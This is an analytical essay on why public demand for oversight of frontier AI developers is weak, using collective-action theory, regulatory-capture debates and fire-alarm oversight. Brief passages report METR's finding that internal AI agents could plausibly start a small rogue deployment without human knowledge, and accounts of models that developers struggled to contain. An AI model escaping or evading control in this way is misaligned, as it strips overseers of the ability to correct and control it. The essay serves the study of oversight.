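# Collective-action barriers to public oversight of frontier AI developers

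## What public oversight of AI developers involves

Public oversight of frontier AI developers means that people outside the companies check what the companies do and whether they keep their safety commitments. Officials, independent reviewers, reporters or interested citizens can do the checking. Most people tell pollsters they want more oversight, yet few organise, pay or vote for it. Political economists would expect this from a collective-action problem, in which everyone in a group would gain if enough members contributed, but each member gains more by leaving the work to others.

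### The companies and what there is to check

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the best-known American examples. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators have tended to use a numerical threshold instead. California's SB 53 (September 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Brundage and colleagues chose performance because it is closer than computing power to what makes a model dangerous. Computing power is more practical in one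 respect, because a company can calculate it before training starts.

Safety testing is the most familiar thing to check. Before a release, developers test whether a model will help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and many publish a summary in a document called a system card. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have adopted such documents unevenly. Even a full card can leave it unclear under what conditions the company ran the test and whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely settles either point.

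Oversight also covers security, especially whether a thief or a foreign government could copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Another part is compliance with the rules developers publish for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These rules set out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Only someone with access to the developer's internal workings can tell whether its staff follow them.

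Developers' internal use of their own models is the hardest thing to check. They use their strongest models for their own research and software, sometimes long before customers get them and sometimes without ever selling them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how these models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some comply with any request, and some can change experimental code or start training other models. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects later products, because internal models help to build them.

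For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and their risks, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of AI agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

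### Why outsiders see so little

Outsiders can learn about an AI model on sale from users' complaints, academic testing and rivals' comparisons. If only employees use the model, outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit their trial protocols and results to regulators before and during testing. For AI, they describe a circle in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". For example, an agency cannot ask for the test results of a model it does not know exists.

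The gap between AI developers' released and unreleased models matters more as it widens. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. She had talked to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

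In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should monitor AI systems by measuring them repeatedly over time. (Clark was at Anthropic when the paper came out.) They said officials could do this with the same access as an ordinary customer. That limit was reasonable in 2021, but an agency that kept to it in late 2026 would miss the models that most worry their developers.

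AI developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A detailed account of a model's safeguards helps people get around them, and an account of how a company trains its models helps its competitors. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) examined what outsiders would need to know about internal models, including how long the models run without human steering and what share of the changes to a company's training process a human expert reviews. For most items, they think publishing a summary and giving the details privately to regulators or trusted reviewers would address the risk. One risk they could not fully remove is that a company that admits to light human supervision may attract public or regulatory scrutiny, which gives companies a reason not to disclose even though such scrutiny is the purpose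 of disclosure for the public.

### The chain of oversight and the ways around it

In a democracy, the public formally oversees AI developers through legislators and agencies. Voters elect legislators, who write the laws, set budgets and hold hearings. Agencies use their powers under those laws to demand records, inspect and penalise. Information has to pass from agencies to legislators and then to voters, or voters cannot judge how well legislators and agencies are doing.

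In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that the incoming Democratic majority in both houses of the US Congress had promised to investigate technology companies, with AI developers' disclosure of safety incidents on the agenda. More than two dozen members of the House had also joined a new AI safety caucus. The caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why AI systems malfunction when they do. These contacts are useful, but they do not adequately replace a legal right to the records.

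Federal agencies had little right to review AI developers' models. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to make such reviews compulsory, with the National Security Agency doing the testing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists other federal bills still pending that month on incident reporting, third-party audits and whistleblower protection. Several states had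 already passed reporting laws.

When the chain is slow or broken, information can get out by other routes. A person can sue the company, and a judge can order it to hand over internal documents, though usually only after someone has been harmed. Independent auditors can publish what they find, if their agreement with the company lets them. Employees can resign and speak publicly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, did so in 2026, saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints his statement. Journalists can also collect accounts from anonymous sources.

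These side channels often feed back into the main one. After Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar urged Democrats to make oversight of the AI laboratories a priority and said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. Political scientists call this fire-alarm oversight, in which outsiders raise the complaint and officials respond. It was weak in this instance because it depended on employees who were willing to risk their jobs, and because readers had no documents to help them check what the sources told Axios.

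### Approving, ranking and acting

The first link in the chain is the public, and people use the word "support" for several different things the public might do.

Gail Pruitt, an invented voter, is a school-bus dispatcher in Toledo, Ohio. In September a pollster asks her whether the government should require independent safety checks on powerful AI. She strongly agrees, and means it. Answering takes her a few seconds. The pollster then asks which issues will decide her vote, and she names electricity bills and the price of her mother's nursing home. In November she votes for a candidate who has promised to hold electricity prices down. The candidate also opposes compulsory AI audits, but Gail has not looked this up and does not know it. A week later a group campaigning for an audit law writes to ask her for $25, and she puts the letter in the recycling.

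Gail approves of oversight, but its salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among those that influence how a person votes or acts, is low for her. Her demand for oversight, meaning her willingness to use votes, money, time or organisation to get it, has so far been zero, which is consistent with her approval. A legislator who reads the September poll will count her as a supporter but won't find her among the people who write, donate and turn up.

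Salience can also be high when demand is low. Gail's neighbour might rank AI safety as the most important issue and still throw the letter away, expecting other people to send the $25. Even evidence of high salience therefore needs careful reading. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines two subjects, so a voter angry about a nearby data centre and a voter worried about untested models would have given the same answer.

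### Incident reports and audit reports

Arguments about oversight often refer to two kinds of record, incident reports and audit reports. An incident report is an account of one safety failure, filed afterwards by the developer or someone else. For example, it might give the date an agent got out of its test environment, what the agent reached, and what staff did about it. An audit report gives an independent reviewer's findings on whether a developer follows the law or its own safety rules. It may cover a whole organisation over many months, and the reviewer may conclude that nothing went wrong.

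When a law requires a company to report an incident, the report goes to a government office, and under state laws such as California's SB 53 it normally goes no further. Brundage and colleagues propose that full audit reports go to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. They also grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. At the lower grades, the auditor largely takes the company's information on trust. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception on any point that matters, but they say nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

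In 2026, oversight in practice depended heavily on what each company would allow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out two weeks later as part of a larger assessment, had more generous terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether they mattered to the findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic supplied internal data to METR over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also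 interviewed staff.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had redacted a lot from the public version and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown competitors how to go faster. He may well be right, but readers still have to trust METR. METR disclosed that in its earlier exercise with four companies, any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected some of its judgement calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

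### Monitoring as a public good

All this checking takes money or effort, and its benefits also reach people who contribute neither. Economists call something a public good when its provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting is the usual example, and monitoring of AI developers fits the description fairly well. Brundage and colleagues point to government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. Any protection this gave extended equally to people who had campaigned for the testers and people who had never heard of them. If the group that wrote to Gail wins its audit law, she will be as safe as the neighbour who sent a cheque, even if she gave nothing. Economists call enjoying such a benefit without contributing to it free riding.

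Oversight is not a pure public good, because a provider can sell some of its benefits separately. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers the risk data they need to write policies, and would spare organisations that adopt AI some of the work of evaluating it themselves. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers, and a hospital choosing between AI products cares about those products. Neither has much reason to pay for a check on an unreleased model that could harm people who are not anyone's customers. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments did not build monitoring themselves, private funders would build it to suit narrow commercial interests.

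METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, so some people evidently will fund a public good of this kind. But the companies it assesses give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and they could stop doing either.

Gail has read neither an incident report nor an audit report, and under most present arrangements she could see at best an edited version. Suppose she could read the full reports or, more realistically, that the group that wrote to her could, and its next letter described a specific failure at a named company. Public attention to AI rose sharply during 2026, so even without the records she may be more willing to act than the theory of collective action predicts. Would details from the records lead her to answer a letter she would otherwise throw away?

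## Why political economy predicts weak public demand

The economist Mancur Olson argued that social scientists had been wrong to assume that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it. If they had been right, a country full of people like Gail would already have a large, well-funded lobby for overseeing AI developers. Most later work on why popular causes are underfunded starts from Olson's argument.

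### Why people leave the cost to others

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) assumes that a group wants a public good, that its members weigh their own costs against their own benefits, and that the group is so large that nobody notices whether one more person has helped. Each member then does best by free riding, so nobody contributes. Olson concluded that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Ostrom writes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

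Larger groups find it harder to act together. Each person's share of the total benefit is smaller, and it is less likely that a few members gain enough to pay the full cost themselves. Finding members, bargaining with them and running an office also cost more. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay the full cost alone. In an "intermediate" group, no single member would, but there are few enough members to notice who isn't contributing. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes.

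Frontier developers are a privileged or intermediate group in Olson's terms, because they are few and each has enough at stake to hire lobbyists. The people oversight would protect are a latent group that includes nearly everyone. Olson thought this kind of difference explained much of the power of business in democracies. He cited an index of American lobbies from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business, and a directory of metal-products trade associations in which 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members.

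Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by offering members something outsiders cannot have, which he called a selective incentive. American doctors joined the American Medical Association for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Compulsion also works, as when a union can make everyone in a workplace join. A group campaigning for AI audits can offer its members a newsletter and social contact but little else, because anyone can read an incident report once it is public. If Olson was right, the mass organisations that take up AI oversight will mostly be ones that exist for other reasons, such as unions, churches and parents' associations.

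People may vote for a cause they would not give money to, because voting requires so little of them. Olson cites Samuel Johnson, who believed that most English people in the eighteenth century wanted the exiled Stuart kings back. Johnson said they would not have given twenty shillings to restore the Stuarts, but would have voted twenty to one to do so. Gail would still put the letter in the recycling, but she might well vote for compulsory audits in a referendum.

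### A ten-dollar gift and a twenty-million-dollar campaign

Suppose a campaign for a monitoring law costs $20 million and raises the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The law would be worth $20 to each of 200 million adults, or $4 billion in all. The public's expected gain from the campaign is a tenth of that, $400 million, or twenty times the campaign's cost. If all the adults split the cost, each would pay ten cents for an expected benefit of $2.

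One of them considers giving $10, which is one two-millionth of the budget. If every dollar has the same effect, the gift raises the law's chance of passing by one in 20 million. The law is worth $20 to the giver, so the expected return on the gift is a millionth of a dollar.

By contrast, a developer that would lose $300 million under the law gains $30 million in expectation if it spends $20 million to cut the chance of passage by 10 points, which leaves it $10 million ahead. The public has more than thirteen times as much at stake, but only the developer has a selfish reason to pay for a campaign.

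Even for someone who understood how much was at stake, a $10 gift would pay for itself only if the law were worth $200 million to them personally. Someone who valued it at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use for the value of preventing one death, would get back 50 cents. Making the decisive gift does not help much either. If the campaign achieves nothing until it has the full $20 million, and it is $10 short, the last donor's $10 delivers the whole 10 points, which are worth $2 to that donor.

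The prediction of weak public demand depends mostly on the assumption that people are selfish. The $10 gift is worth $200 to the public as a whole, so a giver who values a stranger's dollar one-twentieth as much as their own breaks even. Anyone a little more generous should give, provided they believe the campaign's figures.

The developer's incentive to fund a campaign alone depends on the losses being concentrated in one company. If five companies each stood to lose $60 million, each would gain only $6 million from the $20 million campaign, so none would pay for it alone. They would have to share the cost, which is much easier for five companies to arrange than for 200 million adults. The example also assumes that each campaign is unopposed. If both went ahead with equal effect, the law's chances would not change, and the public's $20 million would only have offset the developer's campaign.

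### Why people do not look it up

Learning about a political issue poses the same collective-action problem as contributing money to it. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) assumed that parties want only to win office and that voters want only the government that serves them best. A voter gains from being well informed only if that one vote decides the election. The chance of this is usually so small that even a little effort spent learning outweighs the expected gain, however much the voter would lose under the wrong party. Downs concluded that ignorance of politics is "a highly rational response to the facts of political life", an idea political scientists call rational ignorance.

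Downs listed four reasons why someone might rationally become informed anyway. They might enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to sway other people's votes, or want to lobby the government. Campaigners and industry lobbyists have the last two reasons. Most other people have at best the first, though enjoyment may matter a lot for AI, since many people are interested in AI but not in bank capital rules.

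Downs's argument bears on whether incident and audit records would help people mobilise. He pointed out that taking in information uses time even when nobody charges for it, so people still need time to read a long audit report after it is published. But Downs also described "free" information that people absorb without trying, by talking with friends or listening to the radio while driving to work. People do not absorb a report on a government website this way, but if a reporter turns it into a two-minute item that plays in Gail's dispatch office, she will hear it without having decided to learn about AI.

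Most voters will depend on someone else who has a reason to read the records and pass on the contents. Downs warned that such people choose the facts that favour their own side. He also thought that a government seeking votes would rationally give them extra weight, because they can sway other people's votes and because people who care intensely about a policy are more likely to vote on it alone. People who can pay to inform and persuade others have more influence than their single vote gives them.

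### What industries want and who resists them

When the public is quiet, legislators hear mostly from industry. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry might use its influence to seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, restraints on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Readers have associated the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

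Stigler argues that elections register weak preferences poorly. A traveller who prefers trains to planes expresses that preference with each ticket, but a voter has to express views on railways, schools, defence and everything else through a single vote for a representative. Parties also need both votes and money. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone else, while the people who pay for those favours lose too little from each one to form a coalition against them. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which he estimated cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He thought voters would have rejected it in a direct and informed vote.

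His statistical evidence was more modest than his thesis. He looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold back road freight. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail journeys were longer and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. These factors accounted for half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a second test, on when states began licensing occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trucking result supports the view that organised interests shape regulation, but it does not show that a regulated industry controls its regulator, since railways and farmers also influenced the limits on trucks.

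Stigler's argument suggests that AI developers might accept a monitoring law, rather than block it, if newcomers could not afford to comply. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites Olson and Stigler in arguing against new AI statutes, on the ground that the largest technology companies would shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely on general law, such as liability for fraud and negligence. His concern about company influence is a serious objection to badly designed audit laws, but lawsuits usually bring out a company's records only after someone has been harmed. A revenue threshold, like the one in SB 53's definition of a large developer, also makes a law harder to use against small rivals.

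The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that capture theory was misguided as a general account. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it, and the work led to the 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the book. Wilson argued that the politics of a proposal depend on whether its costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. The table gives his names for the four combinations, with examples from Stanford GSB's teaching document *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

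| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| Costs fall on many | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) |

Capture is most likely in client politics, where a policy benefits a few people and costs many others so little that they barely notice. A law to monitor AI developers would be an example of entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies would bear most of the cost and everyone would share the benefit. Wilson thought such laws were hard to pass but far from impossible. They need an entrepreneur, meaning a politician, official or campaigner who takes up the cause and uses a scandal or crisis to put the industry on the defensive. The usual American example is Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety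 in the 1960s.

Wilson's evidence came from nine regulatory programmes, each described by a different author, and *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's review of the book, describes the approach as diffuse. The scheme is still useful because it classifies changes in policy, as *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains. Two proposals about the same industry can therefore fall into different categories, and lobbyists can try to move a proposal from one to another. Developers, for example, will say that the costs of audits fall on small businesses and users. An audit law also creates a new group, auditors, with a concentrated interest in it. Wilson remarked, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reprints, that if airlines try to capture their regulator, one should expect professors to try to capture the National Science Foundation. By the same reasoning,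 audit firms would lobby for more audits, whether or not the audits were any good.

### When the public pays attention, and how soon

Stigler's legislators can ignore preferences that are weak or unexpressed. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined what happens when people start to care, by studying the rules on corporate takeovers and executive pay in several rich democracies. He concluded in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of his book, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His definition of salience, quoted in Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), is also relative, so worry about AI can grow without AI becoming more salient if worry about electricity bills grows just as fast.

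*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, managers get their way through lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise, more than through campaign donations. This suggests that the $20 million example understates a developer's advantage. The company already employs the people who understand its models, and legislators will want to talk to them whether or not it runs a campaign.

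Some of this influence does not show up in lobbying spending. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) models an agency that wants a strict rule and an industry that wants none and can work to weaken whatever the agency proposes. If the legislature leaves the agency free to choose, the final rule is weaker than the agency wanted by β/2α, where β is how much lobbying hurts the agency and α is how costly lobbying is for the industry. For example, if the agency wants a strictness of 10 and β/2α is 4, the outcome is 6. If β/2α is 10 or more, the agency gives up in advance and the industry does not have to lobby. Low lobbying spending may therefore mean either that a company has little influence or that it has so much that it does not need to lobby.

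Experimental evidence suggests that scandal can strengthen public demand for regulation. For *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States twice. Before the second survey, some read a news story about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and others read a neutral story about an ordinary retailer. The scandal story raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Among those who read it, the share expressing strong support rose from 36% to 50% for centrists and conservatives and from 53% to 63% for progressives.

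The story also made people rate the issue as more important to them personally, and those who rated it as more important were more willing to sign a petition, protest or contact a politician. The survey measured stated willingness, not action. Participants were also spared the search effort that Downs described, because the researchers showed them the story. Outside an experiment, someone has to find the scandal and get people to notice it.

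Even after a corporate scandal, the public may disagree about what it means. In a survey taken after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, 31% of Democrats blamed insufficient regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. A reviewer in Prospect cited these figures when asking whether corporate scandals can still unite people who get their news from partisan sources. The experiment found no significant difference between left and right, but both sides had read the same article.

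People can also work to change how salient an issue is. The four articles that *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* introduces treat salience as socially constructed rather than as a fixed property of a policy area. A developer can try to keep a bill technical and dull, while a campaigner can try to link it to a particular person's story. Commenting on the same articles in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) judged that low-salience lobbying had survived a decade of much noisier populist politics.

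Public pressure for regulation may be ineffective if it comes late. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a growing industry. Policymakers do not yet know the right rules for AI, and they learn mostly by seeing the technology in use. But wider use also makes the industry larger and more politically powerful. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be too powerful for them to do it. Callander lists four sources of this power: the votes of people who work in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy, money, and supporters in electorally important places. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which turned high market valuations into the largest political contributions of the 2024 US election cycle.

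The early leaders in an industry also gain an early advantage in politics, and Callander expects them to lobby for technical standards that suit their approach. He proposes giving authority to an independent agency early, before the industry can resist. He also proposes shaping the industry so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones that employ the most people and have the most public goodwill.

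On this account, incident reports and audits matter more than their immediate use suggests, because they let policymakers learn faster without waiting for the industry to grow. Companies know more than officials about the harms of their products, and Callander cites his own earlier work showing that officials struggle to get this information from them, especially when competition is strong. His essay is short and speculative, and he does not estimate how fast policymakers learn or the industry grows. Nor does he consider that public attention may grow along with the industry, as it did in 2026.

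### People who contribute anyway

None of these arguments easily explains the public-interest groups that already exist. Environmental and consumer organisations have won laws that benefit millions of people who never contributed to them. Critics of Olson have explained this in several ways, some of which apply to AI better than others.

In *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver questioned the claim that larger groups are worse at providing for themselves. If a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a group of 200 million needs only a few contributors who have the money and care enough, and a larger population is more likely to contain them. A monitoring law is a good of this kind. In the example, one person to whom the law was worth $200 million could fund the whole campaign without a net loss, and so could twenty people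 with $10 million each at stake if they could find one another and agree. Insurers might have that much at stake, but hardly any individual does in purely selfish terms, so the argument works for AI mainly if the large contributors also care about other people.

Groups representing diffuse public interests often do form in practice. In a survey of American interest groups published in 1983, the political scientist Jack Walker found that most citizen groups had started with help from patrons, such as foundations, government agencies and wealthy individuals. Patrons let a group form without persuading the public to stop free riding. This is strong evidence against Olson's prediction that latent groups will go unrepresented, but it does little to undermine the prediction that ordinary people will not pay. It also makes the existence of groups poor evidence of public demand. An AI oversight group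 can employ forty people because one wealthy donor cares about the issue, and that donor can also change the group's priorities or stop paying.

Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) argues from cases in Europe and the United States that diffuse interests often win. People suspect narrow interests of selfishness, so companies need a believable case that what they want serves the public, and this leads them to form coalitions with activists and officials. A frontier developer's endorsement of an audit law would be consistent with this account. It would also be consistent with Stigler's, which gives reason to suspect that the company wrote the law to suit itself. The text of the law can help to decide between the two accounts. Trumbull's fits better if the law mainly burdens the companies that backed it, and Stigler's if it mainly burdens their smaller competitors.

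The simplest explanation is that people act because they think it is right, or because they want to say where they stand. Olson anticipated this, writing that someone who gives to a large charity may get a feeling of personal moral worth that non-givers do not, which would count as a kind of selective incentive. But he admitted that if every generous act counts as rational self-interest, no evidence could prove the theory wrong. Moral motives are hard to dismiss because, in the calculation for the $10 gift, even slight concern for strangers is enough to reverse the result. They are a weaker objection to Downs's argument, because people who want to express a conviction can march or post about it, which is more satisfying than reading an audit report. Such motives would probably produce bursts of visible activity and much less patient checking.

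### What is different about AI

Oil quotas raised prices that everyone was already paying, whereas the harms that AI oversight is meant to prevent are mostly in the future, and informed people disagree widely about how likely they are. A law that removes a 1-in-500,000 risk of losing $10 million is worth $20 to a risk-neutral person who accepts that estimate. It is worth nothing to a sceptic who thinks the risk is imaginary, and someone who expects a catastrophe may value it thousands of times more highly. The average value is therefore a poor guide to who will act. This disagreement makes a mass movement less likely but a small, committed one more likely, and Marwell and Oliver expect action under those conditions.

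Olson allowed in a footnote about utopian movements that if a benefit is close to infinite, even a minute share of it, or a minute increase in its probability, can justify a personal sacrifice. The same reasoning applies to people who believe that unchecked AI could kill everyone. Whether or not they are right, their willingness to contribute is consistent with Olson's theory.

Uncertainty about who will be hurt also weakens public demand for oversight. Families who have lost someone to a faulty drug know that they are victims and can find one another. Unlike the drug's other users, they are a small group with a very large stake in the outcome. Nobody can yet say who would be harmed by an unreleased model that escapes its developer's control, so nobody can organise the victims or sue on their behalf. This obstacle is absent where AI has already harmed particular people or threatens to raise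 a particular town's electricity bills.

Many of the people whom oversight would protect also like the products. Culpepper and colleagues note that businesses have at times resisted regulation with their customers' tacit support, and one question on their survey scale asked whether people wanted stricter rules even if that meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. If Gail's depot starts using an AI scheduling program that saves her an hour a day, she has something to lose from a law that delays the next version. In Wilson's terms, some of the cost then falls on many people, and the proposal moves towards majoritarian politics. Monitoring raises this problem less than most AI regulation does, because a company can usually file an incident report without withdrawing anything from sale, but developers have a strong incentive to blur the difference between the two.

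Developers' own employees know the most about the risks and are exposed to them like everyone else. They learn about the risks through their work, so they don't face the obstacle Downs described, the effort of becoming informed, though they may lose their jobs for speaking out. When employees publicly call for more oversight, the industry is less united than the theory assumes, and legislators may defer to them as readily as to their managers.

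### Predictions for the cases

These arguments, with the objections taken into account, give five predictions.

1. Approval of AI oversight will be much more common than action for it, and the gap will widen as the action gets more costly. Many people will agree with a pollster, fewer will vote on the issue, and very few will give money or time. A large organisation living mainly on small donations for AI oversight would count against this.

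2. Developers, their trade associations and groups with wealthy patrons will do most of the organised work on AI rules. Other mass organisations that take part will mostly be ones that people joined for different reasons, such as unions.

3. People will mobilise most readily where the harm is local or the victims have names. They will do so far less over internal models and safety testing, even if experts consider those more dangerous.

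4. Developers will do best on questions that stay technical and out of the news. They will lose ground when a scandal reaches people who were not looking for it and a politician or campaigner is ready with a proposal. If developers keep winning while AI is among voters' top concerns, Culpepper's account is wrong or incomplete.

5. Incident and audit records will affect public pressure mainly through reporters, campaigners and legislators' staff, who have their own reasons to read them. Records that stay in a government office will do little to mobilise anyone. If publishing records makes many ordinary people act without such help, Downs overestimated the obstacle. If campaigners do just as well without the records, access to them matters less than supporters of disclosure hope.

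## How access to company records affects outside pressure

Reporters, campaigners and legislators' staff can press an AI developer about a safety failure only if they can find out about it. Political scientists developed much of the relevant theory to explain how the US Congress oversees government agencies.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In the early 1980s, many scholars thought Congress neglected its oversight of federal agencies, because its committees seemed to do so little inspecting. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress had sensibly preferred "fire-alarm" oversight to "police-patrol" oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, hoping to find violations and discourage new ones. Fire-alarm oversight relies on outsiders' complaints, so it needs rules and procedures that let citizens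 and interest groups examine agencies' decisions and seek a remedy. It saves legislators time, because other people look for the violations and the complaints concern things that voters already care about.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still distinguishes patrols from alarms. Its example of a patrol is the yearly budget hearing, and its example of an alarm is the 2014 scandal over veterans who died while waiting for hospital care. Congress took up the scandal after CNN and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported on it.

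The theory depends on outsiders being able to see the problems they are supposed to complain about. With government agencies, they often can. A farmer who fails to get a permit knows it, and American agencies must announce most new rules in advance and invite comments. A company testing an unreleased AI model has no such duty to the public, and its failures may leave no victim who could complain.

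### Why legislators discount an alarm they cannot check

Even an outsider who sees something has to convince people who did not. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models when a legislator can learn from such a person. An agency proposes a new policy, and an informed outsider tells the legislator whether it is better or worse than the existing one. The outsider may be lying. With probability *v*, someone else then reveals the truth and a liar incurs a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*. Finally, the legislator decides whether to pay for a direct investigation, and accepts or rejects the policy.

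Suppose a campaign group would gain $100,000 in donations and influence from a false accusation, and would lose $500,000 in reputation if anyone exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the group's expected loss is $50,000, which is less than it would gain by lying. If access to company documents raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss rises to $250,000, which is more than it would gain. A legislator still cannot be certain that the group is honest, but can rule out any lie worth less than $250,000 to the group.

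Lupia and McCubbins found that an alarm can also be informative if the legislator knows that the outsider wants the same outcome, or sees an informed person make a sacrifice. If all of these conditions are missing, the legislator learns nothing from the alarm. Employees who give up a well-paid job at an AI developer before speaking out have made such a sacrifice, which helps to explain why legislators listen to them even when they bring no documents.

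Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, apply the idea to voters. They call the people who raise alarms sentinels, and warn that sentinels have biases. Students complain only about grades that are too low, so a professor who relies on complaints won't hear about grades that are too high. A sentinel with extreme views may also raise so many alarms that people stop listening. A watchdog whose donors respond to frightening news could easily report only bad news, and do so often enough that people stop listening.

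Cameron and Gordon are more hopeful about candidates who challenge a sitting politician, but only where voters can check an accusation with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician can call the accusation fake, and many voters will disregard it. Checkable records therefore also help a company that is falsely accused.

### What a readable record can do

Suppose a watchdog group thinks it has a 5% chance of finding a serious failure at an AI developer this year. Exposing one would be worth $2 million to its cause, so the search is worth 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. The group should go ahead if the search costs $50,000, but spend its money on something else if it costs $400,000.

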